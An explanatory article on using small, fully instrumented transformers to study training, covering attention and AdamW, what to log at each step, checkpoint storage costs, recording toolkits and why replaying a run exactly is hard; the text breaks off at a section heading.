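# Small, fully instrumented transformers as testbeds for studying how training works

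## What a fully instrumented small transformer is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A fully instrumented small transformer is one that a researcher trains on modest hardware, with extra code that records each step of training. The code records the data that goes in, the internal activity that results, and every change to the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers who use these networks as testbeds keep the model, dataset and training program small and controlled so that they can repeat and check their experiments.

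Researchers instrument small transformers this fully because people know surprisingly little about the networks they make. Developers write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to read networks from their internals, puts it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. With a small enough model, a researcher can at least keep the whole training history on disk. It is still an open question what complete knowledge of a small run tells us about models that nobody can record so completely.

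### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are usually word fragments in large models and often single characters in small ones. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer small enough to serve as a complete example. Its vocabulary has twelve tokens, the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The only rule in its sequences is that the token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, so 5 3 8 7 + continues with 8. Any token may follow a number.

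The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a learned table. Even small language models commonly use a hundred or more numbers per token. Mahajne and Moldwin used two, so every token is a point on a plane and ordinary plots can show the network's whole internal state. Another learned table supplies a vector for each position in the sequence, which the network adds to the token's embedding.

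Attention then moves information between positions. From each embedding the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three learned matrices that together form an attention head. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α that sum to one. The head's output is a weighted average of value vectors:

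Attnᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Positions later than i get weight zero so that the network can't use the token it has to predict. In the trained model, the query of a plus sign scores highest against the keys of even numbers, and recent even numbers score higher than older ones. On the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the attention output at the last plus sign is almost equal to the value vector for 6.

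A feed-forward network follows: two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, acting on each position separately. Neither attention nor the feed-forward network overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that in a model of many layers the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added since. This is why Barez and colleagues treat the stream as central to the study of mechanisms: researchers can split a computation into the contributions of separate components. (The split is less clean in practice, since most models also rescale the stream between layers.)

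A final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions. In *MiniGPT*, Joseph (2026) trained a character-level model on Shakespeare, so the input "hell" has the target "ello". The text uses 65 characters. A model that gives them all equal probability has a loss of ln 65, about 4.17, and Joseph's model began near 4.20 before training. After training, its loss on text outside the training set was 1.72, which is equivalent to choosing among 5.6 equally likely characters.

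### One training step

Training repeats the same steps thousands of times. In Mahajne and Moldwin's run, the program picks a batch of eight short stretches of sequence, runs the network on them and computes the loss. It then works backward from the loss, using the chain rule, to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly before the next batch.

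The optimizer here is AdamW, a variant of the widely used Adam. For each parameter θ, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and a running average s of their squares. With the settings of this run, the update is roughly

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

s ← 0.999 s + 0.001 g²

θ ← θ − 0.001 · m / √s

(Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, and AdamW shrinks every parameter a little at each step.) Suppose the gradient of one parameter has stayed at 0.02 for a long time. Then m / √s is 1, so the parameter moves by 0.001. It would move by the same amount if the gradient had stayed at 0.0002. But if the gradient has been flipping between 0.02 and −0.02, m is close to zero and the parameter barely moves, even though each gradient is as large as in the first case. Computing the next parameters therefore requires the two running averages, which make up the optimizer state,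 as well as the current parameters and gradient.

Little else is essential. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* fit the whole procedure, including gradients and Adam, into 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. He wrote that "everything else is just efficiency". Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026) tracks this program's loss as it falls from about 3.3 to 2.37 over 1,000 steps. The vocabulary has 27 tokens and ln 27 is about 3.3, so this model too starts by giving every token roughly equal probability.

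### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer, obtained independently of the method being tested. A small transformer can provide ground truth about the task, the training run and the mechanism, and these three kinds are easy to confuse.

The task's ground truth is the rule that generated the data. Mahajne and Moldwin wrote the plus-sign rule, so they know what should follow every plus sign and can count the model's errors exactly.

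In a fully instrumented small transformer, the sequence of data, gradients and updates that produced the model is either recorded or can be recomputed exactly. This sequence is the ground truth of the training run. In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) kept such records for thirteen runs of a small GPT-style model, including the Adam averages and each parameter update.

The ground truth of the mechanism is the algorithm the network uses internally, known because someone planted it or fully reverse-engineered it. Mahajne and Moldwin come close to this by reading their trained network as a six-step procedure: it places each token on the plane, singles out the plus sign through its query, finds the latest even number by its key, fetches that number's value vector, adds it to the plus sign's point so that the result lands in that number's region, and outputs the number. They claim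 near-complete understanding of only the embeddings and attention. They treat the feed-forward part as a map from points to predictions, without analyzing its 32 hidden units.

Knowing what task a transformer performs is not enough to tell which mechanism it uses. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports twelve runs of one three-layer transformer on one task, differing only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Three circuits (sets of components that together carry out a computation) compete to solve this task. To see which circuit prevailed, the researchers had to track the strength of seven circuit components through training.

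A mechanism can also fall short of the rule it seems to implement. Mahajne and Moldwin's network has a context window of eight tokens. When seven odd numbers in a row precede a plus sign, the last even number lies outside the window, so the network cannot use it. This happens for roughly three in ten thousand of the plus signs their data generator produces, so the network can have an error rate near zero without following the rule as written.

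A full record of a training run is not enough to determine the model's mechanism. Wang had every update but still had to switch off components, singly and in pairs, to find out what the predictions depended on. In every pair Wang tested, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. Such tests show how predictions depend on the components, but they don't fully identify the algorithm. Conversely, a programmer can compile a hand-written procedure directly into transformer weights, producing a network with a known mechanism and no training run. A run can also be fully recorded when the task is not fully specified. For example, a researcher can log every gradient of a model that trains on children's stories without having a written rule for what the next word should be.

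Even a complete account of a finished network leaves out its history. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) distinguishes how a circuit works from how it formed and what it displaced. In Mahajne and Moldwin's run, the plus sign moved away from the numbers within the first few thousand steps, and the split between even and odd numbers settled between steps 5,000 and 10,000. The six-step procedure includes neither change, and they could see both only because they had saved a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, every 100 steps.

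### What an ordinary run leaves behind

Most training runs leave a loss curve and a few checkpoints. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a project on compact Romanian language models, also logs gradient norms, the learning rate, speed and memory use. But a gradient norm summarizes the gradients of millions of parameters in a single number, so it doesn't show which parameters changed or which text caused the changes.

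Even on a toy problem, the loss curve alone can fail to show whether a model has learned the task. In the plus-sign run, the loss dropped steeply over the first 2,000 steps and kept falling, but the error on the rule stayed near 90 percent, which is chance level, for about 7,500 steps. The model was learning how often each token occurs and how to tell the plus sign from the numbers.

Joseph's two Shakespeare models illustrate a similar point. The smaller one finished with a validation loss (the loss on text outside the training set) of 1.72 and the larger one with 1.71, but their training losses were 1.53 and 0.61. The larger model reached its best validation loss at step 1,750, then spent more than 3,000 steps fitting the training text ever more closely. The two models were therefore very different despite their nearly equal validation losses, and the loss curves don't show which passages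 the larger one had come to fit so well.

Wang tested this more directly by matching states from different runs that had similar loss, accuracy or step number and comparing what happened next. The matched states developed differently. For example, a capability could hold in one run and decline in another. Wang builds a unified theory of training, learning and inference on these runs and a few image models, but this evidence is far too weak to support it. The narrower finding that loss does not determine how a model will develop is easier to accept, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish it.

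### Where the testbeds came from

Karpathy published minGPT, a short and readable GPT, in 2020. He followed it with *nanoGPT*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described on 2 January 2023 as about 600 lines of Python. About 300 lines define the model and 300 the training loop, and the code is simple enough for a researcher to change any part. It is not fully instrumented, however, and logging of gradient magnitudes is on its to-do list. Karpathy has since deprecated *nanoGPT* in favour of a successor, nanochat, though Wang still used *nanoGPT* in 2026 and Joseph took it as a design reference.

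Small models can write coherent stories if their training text is simple enough. GPT-2 small, with about 125 million parameters, rarely keeps a story coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, suspected that the cause was the breadth of ordinary training text, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. To keep the stories varied, they required each to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of consistent story in almost perfect grammar. Eldan and Li also found the models' internal workings easier to interpret, with some attention heads clearly handling nearby words and others handling meaning. They based this on inspecting attention and activation maps, so it is suggestive rather than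 proven.

Public checkpoint suites such as Pythia gave researchers snapshots of many models throughout training. Later, toolkits such as Pico (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025, in *Language Model Research*) saved gradients and activations during the run.

### Sizes and hardware

These models have from a few hundred to tens of millions of parameters. The matrices in Mahajne and Moldwin's network have 250 parameters in total. *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a guide to the 200-line program, gives a count of 4,192 for the program. The A100 in the table below is an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

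| Model | Parameters | Training steps | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus-sign task (Mahajne and Moldwin) | 250 | 20,000 | laptop processor | 10–15 minutes |
| microgpt (*Karpathy's MicroGPT*) | 4,192 | 1,000 | plain Python, no GPU | about 1 minute |
| Shakespeare, small (Joseph) | 0.83 million | 3,000 | one A100 | 51 seconds |
| Shakespeare, larger (Joseph) | 10.77 million | 5,000 | one A100 | 4.8 minutes |
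| Smallest Pico model (Diehl Martinez and colleagues) | 11 million | 125,000 | sixteen A100s | about 13 days |

The last two rows describe models of nearly the same size that differ mostly in their training data. The Pico model went through 250 billion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as Joseph's. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute training takes. Training on a task with a known rule can also take considerable compute. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes a five-layer model that took a few hours on eight GPUs to train on one artificial task.

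A single GPU is usually enough to train a small language model. Eldan and Li's models, which have up to 33 million parameters, typically trained on one in less than a day, and the Romanian project used GPUs with 24 to 80 gigabytes of memory. Someone without a GPU can still use nanoGPT to train a four-layer Shakespeare model on an ordinary CPU in about three minutes, though it generates worse text.

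Small-scale projects can train increasingly capable models. On *nanochat*'s leaderboard, the time to train a model as capable as the original GPT-2 fell from 168 hours in 2019 to 2.76 hours in February 2026. Eldan and Li were optimistic about what small models can teach, because theirs showed regularities also seen in large ones, such as predictable gains with size. Mahajne and Moldwin are more cautious about their own network. They expect that with more layers and heads, successive updates would interact in ways that can no longer be described as a single push across a plane.

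## What to record at each step, and what it costs

A program can save the whole state of a very small run after every step. In Mahajne and Moldwin's plus-sign network, the matrices and their Adam averages take 3 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers, so all 20,000 steps fit in 60 megabytes. For a model with ten million parameters, saving the same state for 10,000 steps takes 1.2 terabytes, and saving each training example's own gradient takes another 51 terabytes. At that size a researcher has to choose what to save. A program can recompute most of the bulky quantities later, so the researcher can leave those out and log the facts that can't be recovered, which take up very little space.

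### A log for a small transformer

At a minimum, the log should cover everything that influences the rest of the run. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a thorough list. Some items stay fixed during training: the architecture, tokenizer, data files, numerical software, and hyperparameters (settings such as batch size). Others change from step to step, including the parameters, both Adam averages, the optimizer's step count, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of every random-number generator, and the data order with the current place in it. If a run adds up gradients over several small batches before each update, the log should also include the partial sum. Runs in 16-bit arithmetic often multiply the loss by a scaling factor to keep tiny gradients from rounding to zero, and skip an update if the result overflows. The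 log should include that factor and the skipped steps.

The log below covers these items and others that help a researcher understand the run. A tensor here is one array of parameters, such as a single query matrix. A hash is a short value computed from data, and changing even one bit of the data changes the hash.

| When | Field | What it is for | Recomputable later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per run | Code version, full configuration | Knowing which program ran, with which settings | No |
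| | Seeds | Recreating the initial parameters and random choices | No |
| | Libraries, drivers, processor type | Explaining why the same code gave different results | No |
| | Dataset and tokenizer hashes | Confirming that two runs used identical data | Yes, while the files survive |
| Every step | Example identifiers, in order | Finding the data behind an update | Yes, if the seed and loading code fix the order |
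| | Learning rate | Checking the schedule | Yes, from the configuration |
| | Loss of each example | Seeing which examples the model already fits | Only from that step's parameters |
| | Gradient norm and update norm of each tensor | Seeing which parts of the network are changing | Only from that step's full state |
| | Clipping factor | Seeing whether the program shrank the gradient | Only from that step's full state |
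| | Random-generator state | Recreating later random choices | Yes, by repeating every draw since the seed |
| | Hash of parameters and optimizer state | Finding where two runs first differ | Only from that step's full state |
| At intervals | Parameters | Examining or running the network as it was | Only by retraining |
| | Optimizer state | Continuing training from this point | Only by retraining |
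| | Activations and gradients on a fixed probe batch | Following internal changes on the same inputs | Yes, from the parameters |
| Every inference | Input, parameter version | Knowing which model produced an output | No |
| | Interventions | Knowing what the researcher switched off or replaced | No |
| | Activations, attention patterns, logits | Studying how the prediction came about | Yes, from the three fields above |

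The configuration should contain the values that the run actually used. Pico's published default sets a maximum of 200,000 training steps, for example, but its released models trained for 125,000. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, with two strengths of weight decay (AdamW's shrinking of the parameters). Truong's program avoids a similar mismatch by taking the weight decay from the saved optimizer instead of the configuration file when it continues a run from a checkpoint.

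Recording example identifiers is useful even when a seed sets the data order, because the seed reproduces that order only if the program makes exactly the same random draws each time. If a researcher adds a line that generates sample text every 500 steps, and the sampling uses the same random generator as training, every later random choice changes, possibly including the batches. Identifiers are also useful when training doesn't go through the data in complete passes. Truong's program draws each batch of 512 with replacement from about 4,700 training pairs, so a pair can appear twice in one batch and then not appear again for many steps.

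The loss on each example is worth logging because an average can hide which examples the model has learned. Loss is also more sensitive than accuracy. Truong compared training with and without a brief increase in weight decay. Five hundred steps after the checkpoint, accuracy was below 1 percent in 61 percent of cases and above 99 percent in another 14 percent. The difference in accuracy would have been zero for most pairs, even where the loss showed an effect. The losses logged during training come from different examples at every step, so the program has to evaluate a fixed set to get a regular curve for each example.

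The log should include update norms as well as gradient norms, because Adam can move a parameter with small, steady gradients as far as one with large gradients. A researcher who logs only gradients could conclude that a tensor is barely learning when it is changing as fast as others. Many training programs also clip the gradient, scaling all of it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit, so the log should include both the norm before clipping and the scaling factor. If it includes only the norm after clipping, every gradient that exceeded the limit appears to be the same size.

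Logging a hash of the parameters and optimizer state takes a few dozen bytes per step and lets a researcher check whether two runs are still identical and, if not, find the step at which they diverged. Truong points out that matching accuracy is not enough, because two runs that have already diverged can round to the same figure. Truong's test requires the parameters, optimizer state and raw logits to agree to the last bit, and the hash provides the same kind of check for the first two. It doesn't show how far apart the runs are, because a one-bit difference changes the hash as thoroughly as a different model would.

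### What belongs in a checkpoint

Many public checkpoints contain only the parameters, which are enough for studying the network as it stands but not how it would go on learning. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports what happened when training continued after a tiny change to either the parameters or one of the two Adam averages, at ten checkpoints from the training of a small language model. At a sensitive checkpoint, the changed run's update soon differed from the original's by almost the full size of an update, while at a stable one the two agreed to within 4 percent. Changing either Adam average produced much the same pattern across checkpoints as changing the parameters. So a researcher who restarts from the parameters with fresh averages may be studying a different run.

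Truong tested whether summary numbers could replace the full state, using fifteen measurements per checkpoint that covered the weights, the internal representations and the geometry of the next update. Within a run, they helped to predict how the model would respond to the change in weight decay. Truong then used them to match checkpoints from separate runs that should respond alike, and they seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 percent. But 30 percent of placebo versions, in which Truong shuffled the informative part of the measurements between runs, did at least as well. The test covered only one task, one architecture and one kind of intervention, and better summaries may exist, but for now the result is a good reason to save full checkpoints as well as summary numbers.

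A probe batch is a fixed set of inputs run through the model at each checkpoint. If the inputs changed, a researcher could not separate changes in the model from differences between the inputs. Truong keeps two probe batches of 512 pairs each, one from held-out data for measuring activations and one from the training data for measuring gradients, since the optimizer acts on training examples.

The parameter version is perhaps the easiest field to forget when running a finished model. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reproduced an experiment that compares a sequence model's internal states, as saved during training, with the states the same model produces when it is run again. The two sets differed noticeably, but they came from different parameters. The training program saved the states using the last parameters, then automatically reloaded the parameters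 that had scored best on validation. Using the same parameters for both removed 91 percent of the gap with one seed and 90 percent with the other. The program normally discards the last parameters, so the researchers had to change it before they could run this check.

### The storage sum

As an example, a model with ten million parameters might train for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 examples. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so one copy of the parameters takes 40 megabytes. Each of the two Adam averages takes another 40 megabytes.

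| What the program saves | One save | All 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and loss of every example in the batch | 1 KB | 10 MB |
| 1,000 scalars, such as norms | 4 KB | 40 MB |
| Parameters | 40 MB | 400 GB |
| Gradient of the whole batch | 40 MB | 400 GB |
| Parameters and Adam averages | 120 MB | 1.2 TB |
| Separate gradient of every example | 5.1 GB | 51 TB |

A thousand scalars per step, for the entire run, take as much space as a single copy of the parameters, so there is little reason not to log them. Full checkpoints are also manageable if they are spaced out. Saving one every 100 steps takes 12 gigabytes in total, and saving one every 1,000 steps takes 1.2. Per-example gradients are less manageable, so studies that use them to trace behavior back to training examples usually compute them when needed or keep a compressed form.

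Activations can take more space than the checkpoint. For example, a ten-million-parameter model might have six layers, each with six attention heads, and a residual stream 384 numbers wide. With a probe batch of 64 sequences of 256 tokens, saving the residual stream at the input and after each layer takes about 176 megabytes, which is already more than the checkpoint. The attention patterns take about 604 megabytes, because every head has a weight for every pair of positions. Doubling the sequence length would double the first figure and quadruple the second. Since the program can rebuild both from the parameters and the probe batch, it makes sense to save them only for a few steps that researchers will look at often.

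Recording every step can also slow training if the disk can't write fast enough. Joseph's larger Shakespeare model trained at about 17 steps per second, so saving its parameters and Adam averages at every step would mean writing 2.2 gigabytes per second. A fast solid-state drive can write that quickly, but a hard disk can't.

One way to save space is to store each number with fewer bits. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M with sixteen prompts. It compared the most likely next token at every layer and position with that of a 32-bit version. Storing the weights in 16 bits halved the size and changed none of these predictions. With two 8-bit methods, agreement in the final layer was 95 and 88 percent early in training but fell to 71 and 52 percent at the last checkpoint. The public Pythia weights are already 16-bit files, so the 16-bit result doesn't show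 that rounding the weights of a 32-bit run is harmless. A rounded checkpoint is also no longer the exact state that training passed through.

Lossless compression avoids that problem. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) relies on most weights changing little between checkpoints. It stores each weight's distance from its previous value, counted in steps between neighboring floating-point numbers. It estimates how many bits that distance will need from the size of the old weight, because larger weights usually move fewer steps. Over Pythia-70M's training, the compressed size fell from 84 to 52 percent of the original as the updates became smaller. Two models with 32-bit weights shrank only to 71 and 79 percent, because most of the stored bits were low-order digits with no pattern to exploit. Ashok did not test optimizer state, which makes up two-thirds of a full checkpoint.

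Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage even with compression. On part of the large language model BLOOM, saving every 5,000 steps instead of every 10,000 lowered the average compressed checkpoint size from 57 to 53 percent of the original. Because this doubles the number of checkpoints, total storage still grows by about 85 percent.

### Borrowing from crash recovery

Engineers who train large models also want frequent checkpoints, because each failure loses all the work since the last save. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training of OPT-175B on 992 GPUs suffered 112 failures in 90 days. The paper's system, LowDiff, can save at every step. Adam's update rule gives the state after a step from the state before it and the gradient, so LowDiff saves a full checkpoint only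 occasionally and saves just the gradient at other steps. A gradient takes a third of the space of a full checkpoint. LowDiff is for systems that already compress gradients to send them between machines, so its files are smaller still. A variant, LowDiff+, handles uncompressed gradients.

This idea suits a small testbed well. In the ten-million-parameter example, it reduces the record of every step from 1.2 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, and the files contain the gradients, which researchers often want anyway. To recover step 1,700, though, the program has to start from the last full checkpoint and apply each update in turn.

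Other recovery systems are less suitable. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves a layer only when it has changed enough since its last save or its saved copy has become too old. This reduced total checkpoint size by a factor of up to 22.6 when fine-tuning language models. After a crash, the program combines the latest copy of each layer, so one layer may come from step 900 and its neighbor from step 700. Training recovered well, with the loss within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run's. That is acceptable for engineering, but the combined model never existed during the original run, so researchers can't use it to study how the layers developed together.

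### Three recording systems

Pico, by Diehl Martinez and colleagues, comes closest to a general-purpose record. At each checkpoint it saves the parameters and optimizer state, activations and gradients from selected layers, and the batch of training data that produced them. It can also record activations and gradients on a fixed evaluation batch. By default it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and logs scalars every 100. The data come already shuffled, so all the models see the same text in the same order and researchers can work out which examples came between two checkpoints.

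The storage figures for Pico's four released models are a useful check on the arithmetic above. The totals assume 125 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps over a 125,000-step run.

| Parameters | Model and optimizer state, per checkpoint | Activations and gradients, per checkpoint | All 125 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 151 MB | 37 MB | 24 GB |
| 65 million | 863 MB | 176 MB | 130 GB |
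| 181 million | 2.4 GB | 550 MB | 369 GB |
| 570 million | 7.5 GB | 2 GB | 1.2 TB |

The model and optimizer state takes up 13 or 14 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the 12 needed for 32-bit parameters and the optimizer's two averages. Activations and gradients add only about a quarter to this because, by default, Pico records them for just three types of matrix, two in the attention mechanism and one in the feed-forward network.

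That restriction limited a later study, *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, 2026), which compared the structure of gradients across model sizes. Its method treats a gradient as a load on a network of nodes, lets the largest values spill over to their neighbors, and measures how far the resulting cascade spreads. Wang and Du could apply it to only 36 tensors per model, three from each of twelve layers, because Pico had released no other gradients. These tensors contain about 5 percent of the smallest model's parameters and 26 percent of the largest's, so comparing model sizes also means comparing different fractions of the network. The tensors left out of the smallest model include a table of 4.8 million embedding values. Wang and Du acknowledge that they can't assess the effect of the missing parts.

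Wang and Du had even less to work with for the Pythia models, which come with weights but no gradients. Instead they used the difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. This is a sum of many updates, each already rescaled by Adam, and they are careful not to call it a gradient. Their clearest result is that a measure of how efficiently the cascades spread differs by a factor of 3.6 between the smallest and largest Pico models but hardly varies with size in Pythia. The two families may really differ in this way, but the contrast could also come from measuring Pico with gradients at single steps and Pythia with accumulated weight changes. Separating the two explanations would require Pythia's gradients. Scrambled versions of the data gave similar baselines for both families, which rules out some artifacts of the method but not this one.

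Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE*, take the opposite approach and analyze the model while it trains. Every so many steps (500 in their sample configuration), the toolkit runs a set of measurements and logs the results:

- Probes, which are small classifiers, test whether the model's activations contain a given linguistic property, such as which noun is the agent of the sentence.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent coordinates it takes to describe the activations.
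- Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends around the current parameters, based on approximate second derivatives.
- Output checks break down accuracy by type of word and role, so that a researcher can tell a wrong noun in the right place from a complete miss.

Probes need correct labels, and a companion program, ABSynth, provides them by generating artificial sentences along with their structure. In a typical sentence, "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2", it labels noun139 as the agent, noun40 as the thing acted on and location2 as the place. Researchers can set how common each sentence type is and how complex the sentences are. As in natural language, a few words occur often and most are rare.

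To demonstrate the toolkit, Aljaafari and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 50,000 such sentences for 70,000 steps. Probes for central roles such as agent and action stabilized early, while those for location and destination kept fluctuating. Intrinsic dimension dropped early and then rebounded, at about the same time as dips in the probes' confidence. Aljaafari and colleagues see these as linked shifts in how the model represents language. The timing suggests a link, but the evidence comes from a single run in which many quantities were changing at once.

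Unlike Pico, which saves parameters and data, this approach leaves a log of probe scores and dimensions. The log is compact and quick to read, but a researcher who later thinks of a new measurement can't derive it from the old ones, as they could from saved parameters and data. Measurements during training are most useful as an addition to checkpoints, particularly at the steps between them.

Wang concentrates on a different problem, which is how to keep track of where each result came from. Wang's unit of record is the "generation fact", written

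f = (u, τ, ω, z; ρ)

where u is a source that took part, τ the operation, ω the particular occasion on which the program carried it out, z the result, and ρ the role that the source played. Consider the parameter update at step 500. It has several sources, so it gives several facts. In one of them, u is the gradient, τ the AdamW rule, ω this execution of it, z the new parameters and ρ the role "gradient". Another has the old parameters as its source, and another the Adam averages. The new parameters then appear as a source in the facts for step 501, so a researcher can follow the chain in either direction. If an operation yields no result, the fact records that explicitly instead of leaving a gap.

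Before a run starts, a written protocol specifies what the program must record. After the run, a checker rejects the record if any required item lacks its links. Hashes identify the objects, and Wang used these hashes to confirm that every parameter read at inference was a version listed in the training record.

Wang argues that all five parts of the scheme are indispensable and that several established provenance systems are reduced versions of it. Most small experiments don't need the full scheme. In a single uninterrupted run, the step number already links a batch to its gradient and its update, so a table with one row per step is enough. The scheme is more useful when a run branches or when researchers build hybrid models, as Wang did by putting an earlier version of one component into a later network. No single step number describes the parameters of such a model.

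### How often to save

The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tracks how a model's neurons respond to a given construct. Its method was sensitive enough to detect changes over shorter periods, but the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers could not date changes more precisely than that. The spacing was less adequate at the beginning, where the typical profile changed 2.4 times as much between the first two checkpoints as between neighboring ones later in the closely spaced part of the run.

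Wide gaps between checkpoints can change the result of an analysis as well as blur its timing. The difference between two checkpoints is the sum of all the updates in between, so any movement that reverses itself within the gap disappears. Honarvar (2026) measured this effect in *Mode Dynamics*. The method looks for modes, which are directions in which many parameters move together in fixed proportions, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output. Honarvar trained a one-layer transformer of about 13,000 parameters to find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict what had followed it, saving the parameters every 100 steps for 100,000 steps. Honarvar then repeated the analysis using only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint.

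An overlap of 1 means that the five leading modes span the same directions as in the 100-step analysis, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The overlap was 0.850 at 200-step spacing, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. The number of modes needed to account for 90 percent of the effect hardly changed, averaging 3 at the finest spacing and 2 at the coarsest. The finding that a few directions dominate therefore looks robust, but which directions they are depends heavily on the spacing. Honarvar did not analyze every step, so the modes might shift again at spacings finer than 100 steps.

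How much detail a study needs also depends on what it is looking for. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), a study of video data, evaluates each frame at many checkpoints and uses the resulting loss curves to find frames with wrong labels. It scores detection on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On a set of surgical videos, keeping only one checkpoint in ten lowered the score from 92.0 to 85.7. When the errors concerned the order of events, the same reduction in checkpoints lowered the score from 78.5 to 52.3, barely better than guessing.

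Uneven spacing helps somewhat. The Pythia models have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps, which covers the fast early period much better. But important changes can also come late. The plus-sign network began to learn its rule only after about 7,500 steps, when a schedule that is dense at the start would have saved few checkpoints.

For a small enough model, a researcher can save everything. The parameters of Honarvar's transformer at all 100,000 steps would take about 5.4 gigabytes, although analyzing that many updates would be a much larger job. For Pythia-70M, Honarvar's selection of 101 checkpoints takes 28.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and all 143,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes, not counting optimizer state. A researcher who wants every step of a model that size will usually have to retrain the steps of interest from a saved checkpoint.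 This only works if the log contains enough information to make the second pass identical to the first.

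## Replaying a run exactly instead of storing all of it

A training program can recover the state at step 1,750 by loading everything saved at step 1,700 and training for 50 steps. During those steps, it can record quantities it didn't log the first time, such as a separate gradient for each example.

The table shows the trade-off between storage and replay time for the ten-million-parameter run of 10,000 steps. The times assume 17 steps per second, the training speed of Joseph's larger Shakespeare model, which is about the same size.

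| Full checkpoint saved | Storage | Most steps to recompute | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.2 TB | 0 | none |
| Every 100 steps | 12 GB | 99 | 6 seconds |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1.2 GB | 999 | 1 minute |
| Never (seed only) | almost none | 10,000 | 10 minutes |

Saving the state every 100 steps is a sensible default, since any state in between can then be recomputed within a few seconds. But the recomputed steps have to match the original bit for bit. If they don't, the replay produces a state that never occurred in the original run, and the researcher may not notice without a stored hash to check it against.

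### Why the same code and seed can give different weights

Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions on a computer, have a fixed number of digits. The processor therefore rounds the result of nearly every operation, and the final answer can depend on the order of the operations. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers:

(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

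65504 + ((−65504) + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

The largest number in this format is 65,504, and the numbers just below it are 32 apart. The format cannot represent −65,503, so in the second line the processor rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Errors in training are usually far smaller than this, but a training step contains a huge number of sums. A GPU splits each long sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the order of addition as the main reason why two versions of the same operation give different bits. The order can change even on one machine. In some GPU programs, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on tiny differences in timing. Other software times several versions of an operation and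 keeps the fastest, and the versions may add in different orders.

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe several other causes, which they had to remove before they could replay a language model's training on different kinds of hardware. One is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 if the processor rounds the product 1.5129 to 1.51 before subtracting, and 0.0029 if it doesn't. Compilers for different hardware differ in when they use this instruction. Processors also differ in how they treat subnormals, the numbers closest to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

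Random numbers and data order cause much larger differences. The same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. On the Nvidia GPU, the numbers also depend on how the program divides the work among threads. Conventional data loaders give each machine or process its own random number generator and its own share of the files, so using four GPUs instead of two changes the batches. Python's built-in hash function gives different values for the same text each time the program starts, so a loader that uses it to shuffle files will produce a new order on every run, whatever the seed.

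### How a last-digit difference grows

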